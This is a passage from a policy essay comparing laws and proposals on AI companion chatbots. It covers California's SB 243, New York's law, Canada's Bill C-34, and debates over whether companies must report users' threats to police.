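California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours.

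From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The report must not contain personal information. The totals will be hard to compare because a company with more sensitive software will report more referrals. The flags in *Raine* and *Gavalas* are hard to compare for the same reason.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They can also still bring other claims, including negligence, which California courts can presume when a defendant has broken a safety statute. Emma's lawyers are already using SB 243 against Google.

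New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. It defines companions more narrowly, covering only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

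Neither law requires a company to tell a parent or the police. Both rely mainly on referrals to crisis services, which OpenAI says Adam Raine received more than 100 times. A company can comply by using only software to read chats, so these laws reduce users' privacy very little. But California's extra protections for minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company benefits from not finding out a user's age. OpenAI gives up that advantage by predicting users' ages.

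California's SB 243 may have influenced Character.AI, which announced the end of open-ended chat for minors 16 days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law. But Character.AI went much further than SB 243 required, so the law alone cannot explain its decision. Two US senators had also proposed a federal ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted national rules on when AI companies must contact the police, because the companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", as Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge*. At the time, ministers had not decided whether their planned online safety law would cover chatbots.

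The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on June 10, would let AI companies decide whether to call the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would publish guidelines on when a company should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person. The commission would have to consult the police and the privacy commissioner first.

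Each company would also send the regulator a digital safety plan. The plan would include:

- the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any";
- the number of notifications;
- which police forces it notified, and in what circumstances.

The words "if any" would allow a company with no reporting system to comply by saying that it has none. The public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances of each report. The listed items do not include what happened after each report, so readers would not learn how many reports concerned someone dangerous.

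The bill is much stricter about what the chatbot does. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that is open at that moment and staffed by people. This protects privacy fairly well, since those people work for neither the AI company nor the police. But the user can ignore the referral. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggested professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, so it is doubtful that this duty would have prevented the shooting. The wording is also broad enough to cover a passing suicidal thought, and some users who want to talk about one may resent being cut off.

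The bill would not require a company to search its service for "harmful content", but software would still need to read users' messages to detect when to interrupt. The two provisions are compatible because the bill's definition of harmful content does not include a user's own suicidal thoughts. They are harder to reconcile when a user threatens violence, because content that "actively threatens" violence can count as harmful.

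Fines could reach 3% of a company's global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, with higher limits for offenses such as defying the regulator's orders. A company that exercised due diligence has a defense. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and large fines will lead companies to monitor chats more and disclose more of them to the police. More monitoring is plausible because of the duty to interrupt. The prediction of more disclosure is weaker, since the bill sets no fine for failing to report a user. But a plaintiff could cite the regulator's guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does, so lawsuits might give the guidelines some force.

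The bill applies to chatbots that are "capable" of simulating a sustained relationship. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet this test. Later regulations would set the minimum number of users for the bill to apply and could exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose.

The minister would have to start reviewing the law within three years after it takes effect and recommend whether to make police reporting mandatory. The report would be due within a year after the review ended, so Canada may not decide until 2030 or later.

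The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that Canada's bill fell short of what the province wanted. British Columbia sued OpenAI three months later. If the province wins the order it seeks, an American judge may impose duties on OpenAI that Canada's government chose to leave out of the bill.

By December 5, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Debate in committee has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, so the bill's provisions on police reports may well remain unchanged.

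In October, OpenAI published its total of more than 200 referrals. The government had already proposed a bill to make reporting such figures compulsory, and eight American states had sued the company two weeks earlier. Either event could have prompted the disclosure.

### Should companies have to report threats?

Heather Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a March 2026 post for the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology, makes the case for a mandatory rule. She proposes a system modeled on the US law on child abuse images:

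1. A company's software flags a serious threat.
2. The company sends it to a national tipline.
3. The tipline consults a body of experts.
4. The experts decide whether to tell the police.

This would give every company the same threshold and take the hardest decision away from businesses that may be sued over it. The experts would also see cases from many companies. If the police told them what happened next, they could learn which warnings tend to be right, which is hard for any single company to learn from its own few hundred referrals.

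The drawback is that companies would share many more conversations with outsiders. In the invented example above, software wrongly flagged 9,000 harmless users, and the company's reviewers dismissed 95% of those flags before anyone outside saw them. Under Van Dort's proposal, all 9,000 would go to the tipline. The police might visit fewer harmless people, but more strangers would hold records of what harmless users wrote. A company could screen the flags first, but that would give the decision back to the company.

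The proposal could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the national center that receives reports of child abuse images is a government entity or agent. The center had opened a man's email and attachments without a warrant, going beyond what his provider had examined. A threat tipline would probably have the same status, so except in an emergency, its experts might need a warrant to read more of a conversation than the company's employees had.

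Van Dort would not require companies to look for threats, so a company could reduce the reports it had to make by adjusting its software to flag less. The proposal also has a serious limit. It begins with Tumbler Ridge, but she concedes that a mandatory rule may not resolve cases like that one, where it is unclear whether the danger is credible and imminent.

Geist argued the opposite in a newspaper column, which he reposted as *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He thinks making companies liable for not reporting private conversations would encourage them to monitor users more closely, and that a low threshold for reporting could expose people to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts such a rule could be limited to chatbots, because email and document storage services handle private writing too.

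Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and to report each year how often they disclose information to the police. The Canadian minister had to meet with OpenAI's executives to understand its policy. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether its process was sound and whether the company followed it, not by what happened eight months later. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

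Geist's approach protects users' privacy more than any other considered here, and Bill C-34 largely adopts it. But publishing a bad policy improves it only if someone reacts. Users might leave a company that reports too many people, but the strangers whom a user threatens are not its customers and have no similar way to object when it doesn't report a threat. Dangerous users could also learn from detailed criteria what to avoid writing. I think Geist is right about the order of steps, because legislators currently have no figures on which to base a threshold, but the first review comes after three years, which is a long time to wait for those figures.

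### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Some American bills would expand liability for chatbots, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also let states keep stricter rules. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would also make it easier to sue AI developers.

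Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act of 2025 would require companies that run companion chatbots to monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts and immediately tell a parent if the user is a minor. This would make alerts like OpenAI's voluntary ones mandatory for all such services. Companies could no longer withhold an alert when a teenager seems to be afraid of the parent.

Two other proposals would shield developers from some liability, but neither would end the main suits over suicides and shootings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers who publish technical information about their AI from some suits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses it. It would not cover a teenager using ChatGPT alone. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or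 cause $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was far below that threshold.

A federal law overriding state law could do much more. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year pause on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace many of them, with an exception for child safety. The White House's March 2026 recommendations went further on liability, proposing that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. If Congress adopted that rule and courts applied it to damages, the Tumbler Ridge families could lose many of their claims. Parents suing over a suicide would be in a better position, because the person who died had not committed a crime against anyone.

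The November 2026 elections make such a law less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which interprets the results as a mandate for lawmakers to act on AI. But Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring.

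Congress may affect companies sooner through investigations than through legislation. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. A subpoena could reveal how OpenAI decides whom to report long before a new law required the company to disclose this.

### Reporters' protection and users' remedies

The table compares the laws and proposals on the points that most affect a company's decision to report.

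| Law or proposal | Who decides when to tell the police? | Is a good-faith report protected? | What can a wrongly reported user do? | Does a company gain by not looking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 18 | The Act sets the test and the company applies it | No specific immunity | Complain or sue under data protection law | Yes, because the duty starts with awareness |
| EU product liability | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing under the directive | Less, because a court can find a product without safeguards defective |
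| California's SB 243 | The company | No specific immunity | Nothing new | Yes, about users' ages |
| New York's law | The company | No specific immunity | Nothing new | Not about suicide, because detection is required |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | The company, with official guidelines | No specific immunity | Write to the regulator, but not claim damages | Yes, about threats, though its software must respond to them |
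| Van Dort's tipline | Outside experts | Companies would escape the decision, and perhaps liability | Not addressed | Yes |

None of these would compensate a harmless user whom a company carelessly reported. Many such users may not know who reported them. Under Canada's existing privacy law, a company that discloses personal information without consent because of an emergency must tell the person in writing without delay. A separate exception for suspected crimes doesn't require notice, so a company can often avoid giving it. A chatbot law could require notice in both cases, once telling the user would no longer endanger anyone or harm an investigation.

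Protecting good-faith reports would encourage companies to report users, but on its own it would widen the gap between what a company pays for staying silent and what it pays for a false report. In the earlier threshold model, a company facing liability would report anyone with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of committing an attack, partly because a false report cost it only $1,000. If a statute raised that cost to $20,000, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,500, which was society's threshold in that example. Paying every harmless user who was reported would be a mistake, since people could type fake threats to collect the money. Legislators could limit payment to users who were reported carelessly, or make the company pay a fine instead.
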